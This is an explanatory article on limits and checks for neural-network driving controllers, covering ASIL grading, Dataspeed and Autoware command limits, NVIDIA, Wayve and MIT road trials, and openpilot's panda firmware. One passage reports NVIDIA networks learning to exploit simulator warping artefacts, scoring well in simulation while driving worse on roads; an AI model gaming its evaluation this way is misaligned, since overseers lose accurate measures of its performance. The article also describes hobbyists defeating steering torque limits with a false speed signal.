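# Limits on learned controllers in drive-by-wire vehicles: command limits, independent checks and simulation before the road

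## How a driving network's output reaches the wheels

A learned policy is a neural network, trained on recorded driving or in simulation, that outputs driving decisions, a path or control commands. In many new automated vehicles such a network chooses the path, and in some it also sets the steering and acceleration. Its numerical output moves the car through drive-by-wire, which means steering, braking or throttle operated by electronic commands. A drive-by-wire car may still have a mechanical link from the driver to the wheels. Electric power steering, for example, adds a motor to the existing steering column, while a full steer-by-wire car has no column and sends every turn of the steering wheel as a signal.

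Engineers can put several safeguards between the network and the actuators: fixed limits on the size of a command, programs that check a path or correct a command, and a human driver who watches the road. They can also test the network in simulation before it drives on public roads. How much these measures can achieve depends first on where the network's output enters the car's chain of control.

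### From camera to tyre

In the conventional arrangement, cameras (often with radar and lidar) feed a perception stage, which outputs the positions of lanes, vehicles and people. A planner turns these into a trajectory, a path with a speed at each point. A motion controller compares the car's measured position with the trajectory and calculates the steering and acceleration needed to follow it. The by-wire interface translates these commands into the car's own electronic messages, and an actuator, such as the steering motor or the brake pump, produces the force.

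The open-source self-driving system Autoware keeps these stages separate. According to its *Control component design*, the motion controller receives a trajectory and outputs a target angle and turning rate for the front tyres, together with a target velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, in m/s³). The default steering controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises the next few seconds of motion with an explicit model of the vehicle. A simpler alternative, pure pursuit, aims the car at a point some distance ahead on the path. The control message contains no pedal positions or brake pressures. An adapter looks those up in tables for the particular vehicle, because some vehicle interfaces may take a brake pressure and others a pedal position.

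A learned policy can replace one or more of these stages. The rest remain ordinary software, which engineers can inspect and test separately.

### Power steering and the strictest safety grade

The steering actuator in most cars is the power-steering motor. A sensor in the column measures how hard the driver turns the wheel, software calculates how much torque to add, and the motor applies it to the column or the steering rack. A motor strong enough to turn the tyres of a parked car can also turn the steering wheel against a driver pulling the other way.

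ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, grades such hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least critical, to D. Analysts score each hazard for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability by the driver (C1 to C3). A hazard gets ASIL D only if it has the worst score on all three, and a score one step better on any of them lowers the grade to C. Becker, Nasser and colleagues (2018) graded power-steering hazards this way for the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Electric Power Steering System*. In one case, a car moves sideways without a steering command at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic. A collision there carries more than a 10% chance of injuries in the two gravest classes, such driving makes up more than 10% of average driving time, and the driver has little chance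 of regaining control. Unintended self-steering therefore gets ASIL D. The wrong amount of assistance gets a C, since the car still responds to the driver to some degree, and a sudden loss of assistance gets a B, assuming the driver can still steer without it.

The D grade applies to self-steering, which Becker and colleagues define as steering without an input from the driver "or other vehicle systems", or steering against the driver's input. A lane-centring program is one of those other systems, so by this definition a power-steering unit that exactly carries out a network's mistaken request has not malfunctioned. Something outside the unit's core function has to judge whether the request made sense.

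*Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, by Becker, Brewer and colleagues, distinguishes fail-safe steering, which shuts down to a safe state such as purely mechanical steering, from fail-operational steering, which keeps working after any first electronic fault. Which one a car needs depends on its level of automation, usually rated on a scale from the engineering society SAE. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise at all times. At Level 4 it drives without supervision within stated conditions, for example in one city. A Level 2 car can fall back on purely mechanical steering if the driver is attentive, though Becker and colleagues cite studies in which people found it hard to stay engaged in passive monitoring. At Level 4 there may be nobody at the wheel, so the car needs fail-operational steering or a second way to turn,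 such as braking the wheels on one side. A newer ISO guideline for steer-by-wire cars applies to manual driving and excludes automated lateral control, according to the summary in iTeh's *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems — System safety guidelines*.

### Five levels at which a network can act

Suppose a parked van blocks part of the lane ahead. A network could contribute to the response at any of five levels.

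| Level | Example of the network's output | What conventional software still does |
|---|---|---|
| Perception only | A stationary van, 40 m ahead | Chooses the manoeuvre, plans the path, controls the motion |
| Choice among manoeuvres | Pass on the left | Plans the path, controls the motion |
| Path | A line of points that swings 1.2 m to the left | Calculates steering and acceleration |
| Curvature and acceleration | Curvature of 0.002 per metre to the left, braking at 0.5 m/s² | Converts these into a steering-wheel angle and pedal or brake commands |
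| Raw actuator command | Steering wheel 5 degrees left, brake pedal at 10% | At most, applies limits and checks |

A network has direct control when its raw actuator commands reach the actuators without passing through a separate controller, limit or checker. A network whose steering-wheel angle commands pass through an external rate limit does not have direct control, even though it outputs the same kind of command.

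The level of the network's output also affects how much a second program can check. A path gives the car's planned positions over the next few seconds, so the second program can compare them with the positions of obstacles before the car follows the path. A steering-wheel angle of 5 degrees can be harmless or dangerous depending on speed, road and traffic, so a program that receives only the angle has to predict the car's motion.

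### What a steering angle does at speed

The geometry is simple enough to work by hand. Curvature, written κ, is the inverse of the turning radius. For a car with wheelbase *L* whose front road wheels stand at a small angle δ, in radians,

κ = δ / *L*

and at speed *v* the lateral acceleration, the sideways acceleration in the turn, is

*a* = *v*² × κ

At constant speed the lateral jerk is then *v*² times the rate at which the curvature changes.

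Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and its bounds are 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration and 5 m/s³ of lateral jerk, two figures from the UN's steering rules. The car has a wheelbase of 2.85 m and a steering ratio of 15:1, so turning the steering wheel 15 degrees turns the road wheels by one degree. At this speed, an acceleration of 3 m/s² requires a curvature of 3/30², or 0.0033 per metre, which is a bend of 300 m radius. The road-wheel angle is then 2.85 × 0.0033 = 0.0095 radians, a little over half a degree, and the steering-wheel angle is about 8 degrees. The same calculation converts a jerk of 5 m/s³ to about 14 degrees per second at the steering wheel.

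By-wire hardware can move far faster. Dataspeed equips production cars with by-wire kits, and *Steering Velocity Restriction Question*, a support thread about its 2018 kit, gives the maximum controllable rate as 500 degrees per second. The thread also gives a figure of 50 degrees per second, but this is only the speed the wheel must be turning below for the system to be switched on. By the formula, 500 degrees per second at 30 m/s produces a lateral jerk of over 180 m/s³. The wheel would pass the 8-degree mark in about 16 milliseconds.

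A real car would respond later and less violently than the formula predicts. The formula ignores tyre slip, the small difference between the direction a tyre points and the direction it travels, and understeer, the tendency of most production cars to turn less than the wheel angle implies as cornering forces rise. It also ignores the time the body takes to begin rotating and the tyres' loss of grip at a lateral acceleration of around 10 m/s² on a dry road. The conversion from steering wheel angle to road wheel angle is approximate too, because the gear ratio may vary with angle, according to Autoware's *vehicle status steering status*. The calculation still shows that ordinary steering at motorway speed uses only a few degrees of a steering wheel that can turn through hundreds.

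### What the interfaces accept, and which limits the user must set

Dataspeed's *Universal Lat/Lon Controller User's Guide* (December 2022 revision) describes a controller in the firmware of the company's kits that takes two inputs. One is a speed or an acceleration, and the other is a curvature or a yaw rate (how fast the car's heading changes). The controller converts curvature into a steering-wheel angle with the geometry above, but uses an exact arctangent instead of the small-angle approximation. The calculation is open-loop, so it does not correct the angle if the car turns less than the formula predicts.

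The user sends the limits in a separate configuration message. The lateral acceleration limit can be set from 1 to 12.75 m/s², with a default of 4. The controller converts it into a maximum steering-wheel angle that is inversely proportional to the square of speed. At 30 m/s, the default allows the example car about 11 degrees. The highest setting exceeds the lateral acceleration that ordinary road tyres can sustain, so choosing it effectively removes the limit on cornering.

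The guide describes a yaw acceleration limit that restricts how quickly the steering moves. It can be set from 0.5 to 5.1 rad/s², with a default of 1. Lateral jerk at constant speed equals speed times yaw acceleration, so at 30 m/s the default permits 30 m/s³, six times the bound in the example, and even the strictest setting permits 15 m/s³. An engineer who wants no more than 5 m/s³ on a motorway has to enforce that limit upstream of this controller.

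The default limit on deceleration, 1.5 m/s², was chosen for smooth changes of speed and can be too low for emergency braking. If the policy commands a speed of zero at 30 m/s and nobody has changed the default, the car needs at least 300 m to stop. At the highest setting, 6 m/s², it needs about 75 m.

If Dataspeed's controller receives no configuration message for one second, every limit reverts to its default, so a user who had chosen a cautious lateral acceleration limit of 2 m/s² would be back at 4 m/s². The controller also yields control when another program sends steering commands straight to the actuator, and its steering limits then stop applying. The guide presents this as a feature because it lets an emergency braking system under test take over the brakes. A learned policy that sends raw steering angles would bypass the limits in the same way. The guide's published tests, on a Chrysler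 Pacifica, cover how well the car tracks a commanded speed, but not the steering limits.

Dataspeed's newer message format supports commands down to the raw actuator level. *SteeringCmd*, its steering message for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common software framework for robots, accepts a torque, an angle, a curvature, a yaw rate or a percentage of full lock. Each command can include its own rate limit, up to 1,016 degrees per second. Zero selects the firmware's default, and infinity removes the limit. For the brakes, *ds_dbw_joystick_demo*, Dataspeed's example program for driving the car with a game controller, offers pressure, torque, acceleration or pedal position.

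In the strict sense, a command limit is a fixed bound on the size or rate of change of a command, enforced by something outside the learned policy. A rate field that the driving program fills in itself does not qualify. Dataspeed has added protection on the vehicle's side. ROS's *Changelog for package ds_dbw_msgs* records speed-dependent command limits in January 2024, support for a separate monitor module in April, and braking on loss of communication in June.

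Autoware limits commands in *vehicle_cmd_gate*, a program that runs between the motion controller and the vehicle adapter. The program selects one source of commands (the motion controller, an external operator or the emergency handler), then clips the selected command to limits on lateral acceleration, lateral jerk, steering angle, steering rate and the difference between the commanded and current steering angles. The user sets each limit at several speeds and the program interpolates between them, so the limits can allow full steering in a car park and very little on a motorway. A second set of limits applies while the car is switching to autonomous mode.

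Autoware's developers say this filter is meant to remove abnormal values, not to improve comfort, and that if it acts often, the controller upstream probably needs tuning. The gate publishes a signal whenever it intervenes. Dataspeed's steering interface likewise reports when it is limiting a command's value or rate, according to ROS's *SteeringReport*. Logging such signals over many kilometres would show how often a learned policy's commands exceed the limits.

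### Four safeguards and what each can catch

A **command limit** uses only the command and a few measurements of the car, mainly its speed and current steering angle. It can reduce a command or make it take effect more slowly. It has no information about the road, so it allows 8 degrees of steering into an oncoming lorry just as it allows 8 degrees round a bend. It also restricts a sharp swerve even when the swerve is correct.

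A **path checker** is a separate system that accepts or rejects a planner's proposed path before the vehicle follows it. It needs data on the road and obstacles, preferably from sensors or software that the planner does not share, because if both systems miss a pedestrian, the checker could accept a path that hits them. The checker does not produce a replacement path, so it depends on a fallback, which is what the vehicle does when a command or path is rejected, such as braking to a stop or returning control to the driver. It also cannot catch errors that the motion controller makes after the path is accepted.

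A **safety filter** is an algorithm that replaces an unsafe command with the nearest command it calculates to be safe, usually by solving a small optimisation problem many times a second. It can adjust a command slightly, whereas a checker could only reject it. The filter needs the positions of whatever the car must avoid and a model of how the car moves, and its guarantee is only as reliable as these two inputs.

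A human supervisor in the driver's seat has the fullest view of the road and can change everything through the wheel and pedals, provided the software doesn't cancel the intervention. In Dataspeed's kit, a driver who touches the wheel or a pedal switches the controller off, but the program that issues the driving commands can clear this override with a single bit. The newer steering message also has a flag to ignore all future overrides, which is off by default in the joystick program.

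The driver may also react too late. Suppose the example car is travelling straight at 30 m/s when the policy wrongly steers as hard as lateral acceleration and jerk limits of 3 m/s² and 5 m/s³ permit. On the same idealised geometry, the car drifts about 0.8 m sideways in the first second. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m on each side, so it is still just inside its lane. But it is moving sideways at about 2 m/s, and a driver who starts to counter-steer then cannot stop it before it crosses the line, even at the limit of the tyres' grip. Without the jerk limit, the drift in the first second would be about 1.5 m. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car drifts 2.2 m before the correction begins, even with both limits in force, and much of it is in the next lane.

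## The first learned controllers on real roads: NVIDIA, Wayve and MIT, 2016 to 2020

In the first road trials of learned controllers, the main safeguard was a person in the driver's seat. Between 2016 and 2020, groups at the chip maker NVIDIA, the British start-up Wayve and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) each let a neural network steer a car. None of the three papers that introduced these systems describes a path checker, a safety filter or a command limit on steering, though the by-wire hardware may have had its own limits.

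### NVIDIA: one camera, one steering command

NVIDIA's project had two predecessors. ALVINN, a small network from Carnegie Mellon University, steered a vehicle on public roads in 1989. In the early 2000s, the US defence research agency DARPA funded DAVE, in which a network drove a radio-controlled model car. The car travelled about 20 m between crashes in complex surroundings.

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, applied the idea to a Lincoln MKZ with drive-by-wire. Their network, with about 250,000 parameters, converted the image from one forward-facing camera into one number, the curvature of the path the car should take. Curvature does not depend on the geometry of a particular car and, unlike the turning radius, stays finite on a straight road. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the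 Lincoln's own adaptive cruise control handled speed, and a safety driver was always ready to take over. The team first drove on private roads around its office and moved to a public road the next day.

The training data came from about 72 hours of human driving. People rarely stray far from the lane centre, so a network trained only on images from their driving has no examples of how to recover from a mistake. The team therefore added images shifted sideways or rotated, and paired each with a command that would bring the car back on course within two seconds. In a trial before the Lincoln arrived, a network steering a small wheeled robot kept drifting off a bicycle path after a few tens of metres until the team added rotated images.

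Before each road test, the team ran the network in closed-loop simulation, in which the network's steering affects what it sees next. The simulator fed the network a frame of recorded video, moved a virtual car as the network steered, and warped the next frame to approximate the view from the car's new position. If the virtual car strayed more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. The recordings covered about three hours and 100 miles (160 km) of roads in New Jersey.

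### The autonomy measure

To turn the count into a score, Bojarski and colleagues assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, enough for a driver to take control, re-centre the car and restart the system. They then calculated

autonomy = (1 − number of interventions × 6 s / elapsed time in s) × 100%

At six seconds each, ten interventions in 600 seconds count as 60 seconds without autonomy, so the score is 90% even though the car needed an intervention once a minute on average. A score of 98% still means an intervention every five minutes, or every 4.5 km at the recorded routes' average speed of 54 km/h. The formula also counts the same six seconds whether the car drifted gently over a lane line or swerved towards a lorry.

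On the road, the team measured the share of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. On a typical drive from the office, the share was about 98%. The car also drove 10 miles (16 km) of the Garden State Parkway, a multi-lane motorway, without an intervention. This was a modest result, since Bojarski and colleagues reported in 2020 that early versions of the system averaged about 10 km between required interventions on that road. If failures came at random at that rate, about one 16 km drive in five would have none.

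### What went wrong later, and what NVIDIA changed

NVIDIA prepared a public demonstration on a closed course for the 2017 Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas. It trained the network on recordings of the course made in rainy weather. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes when the fencing and banners around the course changed as well. The team had to retrain the network on site with new recordings.

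The simulator also gave misleading results. In 2019, new networks scored better and better in simulation while their driving on the road became less stable. The simulator warped images as if the world were flat, which distorted anything that stands up from the ground, such as a lamp post. These distortions showed how far the virtual car had moved from the recorded path, and the networks had learned to use them to follow the human driver's path. They could not do this on real roads, where the distortions are absent.

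To test for this, Bojarski and colleagues recorded the same motorway twice, once with the driver near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. A network that relies on the road should keep to the centre in both simulations, while one that relies on the distortions should copy the driver's offset. On a scale from 0% (no effect) to 100% (an exact copy of the offset), networks often scored above 50%. The team then changed the training target from the driver's path to the lane centre, which human labellers had marked. The scores fell below 5%, and road performance also recovered.

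The 2020 version of the network output a trajectory up to 100 m long, which a separate controller followed, instead of a steering command. The same steering command can produce different paths depending on the car, the road surface and its sideways slope, and it is hard to combine with the output of an obstacle detector. In terms of the five levels above, the output had moved from curvature to path. This version averaged about 500 km on motorways between takeovers, not counting places where motorways split or merge. On a 1,300 km trip from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, it needed one motorway intervention.

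### Wayve: learning from the driver's takeovers

NVIDIA's network learned by imitating human drivers. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward. The program learned by trial and error on the car itself, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy weighing 500 kg, with motors added for the brake and steering.

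The network received a camera image and the car's speed and steering angle. It output a steering angle on a scale from −1 to 1 and a target speed in km/h. A conventional controller worked the throttle to reach that speed. The paper mentions no comparable controller for the steering, so the network's control of the Twizy's steering was close to direct.

The reward at each moment was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took over, so the total reward grew with the distance driven before a takeover. This required no map or measurement of the lane. A takeover both protected the car and served as the training signal that the policy had failed. The driver could disengage the system by using the brake, throttle or steering wheel, by switching automation off or by pressing an emergency stop. An episode also ended if the car's measured speed exceeded 10 km/h, a limit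 that did not apply to the speed command. If another road user needed the road, the driver could end the episode and undo it, restoring the network to its earlier state.

During training, the algorithm explored by adding random noise to the network's actions. Kendall and colleagues had to tune the noise with the driver in mind, because stronger noise exposes the network to more situations but is harder for the driver to anticipate.

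They made most of these choices in a simulator of randomly generated country roads. They used it to set the learning rates, the number of training steps between episodes (250) and the weight given to future reward. They also found that choosing from a fixed set of steering angles made the car jerky, and that ending episodes early in training produced better policies. The simulated car learned to follow its lane within 10 episodes. They transferred only the settings to the Twizy, adjusting the noise for its handling, and restarted the network from random values.

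A network that worked directly from pixels was trained to drive a 250 m stretch of private road. After 35 episodes and 37 minutes of training, it still needed one takeover in its test. A second version first compressed each image with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce an image to a few numbers from which it can rebuild the picture. After 11 episodes, 15 minutes and 195.5 m of driving in training, it drove the whole stretch without a takeover. Driving straight ahead led to a takeover every 22.7 m, so the road did require steering. These are the best results for each version, and the test covered only one stretch of road.

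Low speed limited the effect of steering errors, much as a command limit would on a motorway. At 10 km/h, or 2.8 m/s, a turn of 5 m radius, which is near full lock for a small car, produces a lateral acceleration of about 1.5 m/s², half the bound in the motorway example. Such an error would still move the car about 0.75 m sideways in the first second, but a driver braking at 6 m/s² could then stop it in less than a metre. The method needs errors to be this harmless because the network improves by making them until somebody takes over. As the driving gets better, takeovers become rarer and the network has less to learn from.

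### From simulation to a full-size car

Training in simulation spares a driver those errors, but the policy then has to work with real images. *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (Bewley, Rigley and colleagues, 2018), also from Wayve, describes a network that learned to steer in a cartoon-like virtual world by imitating a simulated autopilot. The same system learned to translate between simulated and real images, without any recorded steering from real roads. At 10 km/h on a 250 m private road, it drove 3 km without an intervention, while the alternatives needed one every 9 to 28 m. The team then tested it on quiet side streets in Cambridge when there was no other traffic. The car drove well there only when the translation succeeded. If the system translated a parked car into footpath, the driver had to intervene.

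Bewley and colleagues also compared the policies on recorded images, using the average difference between each policy's steering and the human's. On a scale where full lock is 1, a policy that always drove straight had an error of only 0.019, because most recorded driving is nearly straight. The policy that completed 3 km had an error about four times as large, 0.081, even though it drove better on the road, where the always-straight policy needed human intervention every 23 m.

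In 2019, engineers from Volkswagen and the Polish company deepsense.ai tested simulation-trained driving policies in ordinary traffic. They used a full-size passenger car, whereas their paper, *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving* (Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2019), describes Wayve's car as a one-person vehicle. The network handled the steering, in most versions by commanding it directly, while a conventional controller managed the speed, which ranged from 15 to 30 km/h. The simulation had contained no moving cars or pedestrians, so the team told the safety driver to take over in any potentially risky situation. In more than 400 test drives on nine short routes, simulation scores poorly predicted which of the reasonably good policies would do best on the road.

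MIT's group had submitted its own paper two months earlier. *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation* (Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2020) describes VISTA, a simulator built from recordings of human driving. NVIDIA's simulator assumed flat ground, but VISTA estimates the depth of each point in a recorded image and redraws the scene from the virtual car's position, which can be up to 1.5 m to the side of the original and rotated by up to 15 degrees. The network received a fixed reward for every step until the virtual car was more than one metre from the recorded path. It received no information about how the human had steered. Training stopped once the virtual car had driven 10 km without leaving its lane.

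The team then installed the network in a 2015 Toyota Prius V, with no further training. The network commanded curvature, which a simple vehicle model converted into a steering angle. The car drove at a constant 20 km/h on over 3 km of rural roads that had no clear lanes or edges and were not in the training data. A test driver intervened whenever the car left its lane.

Amini and colleagues compared this policy with three others, training each kind three times and testing it on every road:

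| Training method | Result on the test roads |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in VISTA | No interventions in over 10 km |
| Imitation of real driving, with shifted camera views as at NVIDIA | Best of the other three, but needed interventions |
| Simulated labels plus unlabelled real images, following Wayve's approach | One intervention every 700 m |
| Simulation with randomly varied weather, light and colours | One intervention every 220 m |

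The researchers also started the car at 15 places on the track, either well to one side of the lane or angled away from it. A run counted as a recovery if the car returned to the lane centre within five seconds. On average, the VISTA policy recovered more than twice as often as the imitation policy. The imitation policy did better when the car started to one side, but the VISTA policy still led by about 30%. All the policies did worse when the car started at an angle, because this required sharper steering with less room for error.

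The recovery tests are better evidence than the kilometres driven without incident, because they deliberately placed the car where a mistake would have left it. They do not show that reinforcement learning caused the VISTA policy's advantage. That policy had also trained on a much wider range of positions than the imitation policy, and either difference could explain the gap. *Learning Stability Attention in Vision-based End-to-end Driving Policies* (2023) later used VISTA to train by imitation again, with model predictive control supplying the correct steering. MIT News reported that an open-source version, VISTA 2.0, made the simulator available to other researchers.

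### How much a short drive can prove

If failures occur at random at a constant rate, a drive without one establishes with 95% confidence only that the car's average distance between failures exceeds a third of the distance driven. If the car fails once during the drive, the distance is divided by about 4.7 instead of 3.

| Drive | Distance and takeovers | Average distance between takeovers, at least (95% confidence) |
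|---|---|---|
| Wayve, trained on the car | 250 m, none | About 80 m |
| Wayve, trained in simulation | 3 km, none | 1 km |
| MIT | Over 10 km, none | A little over 3 km |
| NVIDIA, 2016 motorway drive | 16 km, none | About 5 km |
| NVIDIA, North Carolina trip | 1,300 km, one | About 270 km |

Even these bounds are too favorable to Wayve and MIT, because their cars repeated the same short roads. The takeovers are also not equivalent. MIT's driver intervened when the car left its lane, Wayve's when it left the lane and could no longer recover, and Volkswagen's whenever a situation looked risky. What would have happened without each takeover is unknown, so the counts cannot separate a near-collision from a wobble that the car would have corrected.

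The drives tested little besides lane-following. NVIDIA's network did not control speed, so it could not brake for a pedestrian. MIT's car held a constant speed, and its simulator could not yet generate other moving vehicles. Wayve's policy chose a speed, but the team kept the road clear of traffic.

There is even less evidence on the safety driver. None of the three original papers reports a test in which the team deliberately gave the car a wrong command and measured how quickly the driver caught it. Success in such a test at 10 or 20 km/h would not show that a driver could catch the error on a motorway, where there is far less time to react.

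## openpilot: steering and braking limits in firmware

Customers drive the cars that run openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the American company comma.ai, whereas project staff sat in the driver's seat in the NVIDIA, Wayve and MIT trials. A customer connects comma's camera device to an ordinary production car, and a neural network on the device steers and, on many car models, also sets the speed. The company's post *openpilot 0.10* (2025) reports 20,000 users.

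In openpilot, comma limits how quickly a wrong command can change the car's motion, so an attentive driver has time to react. A separate chip enforces these limits. Because openpilot is a Level 2 system, comma does not guarantee that the network will choose the right path.

### Two computers

Most recent cars have drive-by-wire controls, because lane-keeping assistance and adaptive cruise control need them. Commands travel over CAN buses, the shared wiring on which a car's computers exchange short messages. A wiring harness from comma splits one of these buses, and openpilot sends its own commands in place of the factory system's.

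The network, the planning software and the screen run on the device's main computer. In 2018 comma classed everything on that computer as "quality management", the ISO 26262 category for functions that need no safety grade. By this reasoning, a bug in the path planning makes openpilot worse but not unsafe, because the driver is there to correct it. The company added that no driver-assistance system then on the market had a safety guarantee for its perception or planning.

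The panda, a microcontroller running a program written in C, sits between the main computer and the car. It has no camera or map. It checks each outgoing message against a set of rules for that model of car and blocks any message that breaks them. Autoware's gate, by contrast, reduces an excessive command to the permitted value and sends it on. If the panda keeps blocking steering messages, the power-steering unit receives no steering requests from openpilot, and the driver has to steer.

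*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on comma's blog, defends doing nothing as the fallback for every violation, on the grounds that this is always a safe option at Level 2. Drivers must never rely on the car to start or continue an action, but they should be able to rely on it not to jerk the wheel and not to carry on after they press the brake.

### When the panda lets commands through

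According to the documentation of *opendbc*, the project that contains the panda's rules for each car, the panda starts in a silent mode and sends nothing to the car. The main computer must then select a safety mode. One mode allows every message, but comma's release firmware disables it, so developers who want it must compile and install a separate version.

In the mode for a particular car, the panda also requires a variable called `controls_allowed` to be true before it passes on steering and speed commands. It sets the variable to true when the driver switches on cruise control, and to false when the driver cancels cruise control or touches the brake pedal. It then blocks openpilot's commands from the main computer until the driver engages the system again. *openpilot Safety*, an early description covering Hondas and Toyotas, explains that the panda reads the pedals from the car's own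 messages. A crash or bug on the main computer therefore cannot stop the panda from detecting that the driver has braked.

Pressing the accelerator used to disengage openpilot, as braking does. Many users disliked this, and unofficial versions of openpilot often omitted the two lines of code responsible. In 2022 comma added its own setting, under which openpilot stays engaged but the panda blocks all acceleration and braking commands while the driver's foot is on the accelerator. The company's current *Safety* page names only the brake pedal and the cancel button as ways to retake control immediately.

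A driver can also overpower openpilot at the steering wheel without switching it off. The 2018 rules required this to take less than 3 Nm of extra torque. On a wheel 38 cm across, that is a pull of about 16 N at the rim, roughly the weight of 1.6 kg. The rules also required openpilot to cancel if the driver unlatched the seat belt or opened the door.

### The limits and how they changed

comma's 2018 rules for new car models stated most steering limits by their effect. After a completely wrong steering command, the driver had to have at least one second to react before the car deviated significantly from its path. The same applied if openpilot suddenly stopped steering in the middle of a bend. Engineers then had to turn these requirements into numbers for each steering system.

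| | Early Toyota rules | General rules, 2018 | Toyota settings, about 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum acceleration | 0.15 g (1.5 m/s²) | 2 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² (2 m/s² permitted) |
| Maximum braking | 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²) | 3.5 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| Steering | Torque takes at least 1.5 s to reach its maximum | At least 1 s for the driver to react | Torque takes at least 1.0 or 1.5 s to reach its maximum, depending on the car |

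The 2024 settings belong to the main computer, which limits its own commands before the panda checks them. On Toyotas, the main computer and the panda have both applied limits since the early versions of openpilot. The steering unit adds a third check by ignoring torque requests outside its own range.

On most Toyotas, the steering command is a torque request between −1,500 and 1,500 units. The main computer updates it 100 times a second and may raise it by 10 or 15 units each time, so going from zero to a full request takes the 1.5 or 1.0 seconds shown in the table. It may lower the request by 25 units each time, so a full request can drop to zero in 0.6 seconds. Another rule keeps the request within 350 units of the torque the motor is producing. Without it, a request could build up while the motor was not responding and then take effect all at once.

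General Motors' steering units accept requests for up to 3 Nm of torque from a lane-keeping system. comma's settings for these cars allow the requested torque to reach that value in 0.9 seconds, and reduce it if the driver steers against it with more than a set amount of torque.

A torque limit restricts the car's motion only indirectly, because the same torque can produce different cornering on different cars and at different speeds. On the 2023 and 2024 Toyota RAV4, openpilot instead requests a steering-wheel angle, and a limit on how fast that angle changes is easier to convert into a limit on the car's motion. At 75 mph (34 m/s), the 2024 settings allow the angle to increase by up to 7.5 degrees per second, which comma's engineers estimated would produce a lateral jerk of about 2 m/s³. The simple geometry used earlier for the example car would give about 4 m/s³ for a RAV4. Understeer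 probably explains the difference.

### Where 0.9 seconds might come from

The current *Safety* page gives the steering limit as the 0.9 seconds the car takes to move one metre sideways at maximum actuation. The page attributes this limit to two ISO standards, 11270 for lane keeping and 15622 for adaptive cruise control, but shows no calculation. ISO 11270 gives example limits of 3 m/s² for lateral acceleration and 5 m/s³ for lateral jerk at speeds from 20 to 30 m/s, which are enough to calculate comparable times.

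Suppose first that the car is travelling straight and the full 3 m/s² appears instantly. The sideways distance after time *t* is ½ × 3 × *t*², which reaches one metre when

*t* = √(2 / 3) = 0.82 s

Now suppose the acceleration builds up at 5 m/s³. It takes 0.6 seconds to reach 3 m/s², and by then the car has moved 5 × 0.6³ / 6 = 0.18 m and is travelling sideways at 0.9 m/s. The remaining 0.82 m takes a further time *s*, where

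0.9*s* + 1.5*s*² = 0.82

This gives *s* = 0.50 seconds, so the total is about 1.1 seconds.

comma's figure falls between the two. A car that obeyed both example limits would have moved only about 0.6 m after 0.9 seconds, so the company must have assumed something harsher than that. A constant 2.5 m/s² would produce 0.9 seconds, as would an acceleration that rises to 3 m/s² in 0.17 seconds, or a car that is already drifting slightly when the error begins.

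The choice of one metre matters as much as the time. The example car has 0.85 m to spare on each side of its lane, so it crosses the line before it has deviated by one metre, after 0.75 and 1.03 seconds in the two calculations above. At one metre it is moving sideways at about 2.4 m/s, so a driver who starts to correct only then will end up well into the next lane.

comma did go further than the early research teams by giving cars wrong commands on purpose, a method known as injection testing. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the company added the panda's steering limits after such tests. The post does not say which cars it tested, at what speeds, or how quickly the drivers reacted.

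### Why a false speed defeats an outside limiter

After the panda applies its limits to a steering command, the car's power-steering unit applies its own. comma sends only message types that the manufacturer designed for driver assistance, and the steering unit limits the torque it applies in response, usually according to the car's speed. The company has used the example of automatic parking to explain why it would not rely on the panda alone.

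Turning the tyres of a stationary car takes a lot of torque, so many cars have a parking mode in which the steering unit accepts strong commands at low speed. Some hobbyists wanted that strength on the road, and could get it by sending the unit a false speed, such as 5 mph while the car was on a motorway. The unit would then calculate its torque for a barely moving car, and at motorway speed this could turn the wheel fast enough to roll the car over or send it off the road before the driver reacted. comma tried it in a Toyota Prius on a closed airstrip, and the engineer who described the test had expected the car to flip.

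A chip outside the steering unit might prevent this by limiting how fast the steering angle changes. The chip needs the actual angle, which it gets from a sensor that the manufacturer did not design for safety-critical use. Such sensors can fail or give false readings, and an outsider does not know how often. The steering unit does not need this sensor to limit the rate, because it can calculate the rate from how it drives the motor. It could also limit torque to suit the speed, but the speed it receives is false. comma concluded that no outside device could make the arrangement safe, even one built to ASIL D, and noted that the panda does not meet that grade.

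An independent motion sensor could detect the violent turn without relying on the steering angle, but only after the turn had begun. Hardware as fast as Dataspeed's kit can exceed a safe steering angle for motorway speeds almost immediately, so a limiter has to act before the motor moves. It also needs a reliable speed measurement to set how much movement to allow.

Some of the panda's limits vary with speed, which it reads from the car's messages. Comma's engineers estimated that if the RAV4's low-speed limits were applied at 75 mph by mistake, the permitted jerk would double to about 4 m/s³. They considered this acceptable partly because Toyota's steering unit has its own stricter limit. The same settings would offer less protection in a car whose steering unit lacked such a limit.

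### Testing the limiter

Because the safety case depends on the panda's program, comma tests it more strictly than the rest of openpilot. Automatic checks run whenever a developer changes the code. The program cppcheck searches the code, without running it, for common errors and violations of MISRA C:2012, a set of rules that bans risky uses of C. The compiler treats every warning as an error. Unit tests send the safety code simulated messages for each supported car variant and confirm that it passes or blocks them correctly. Separate tests run on the panda hardware itself.

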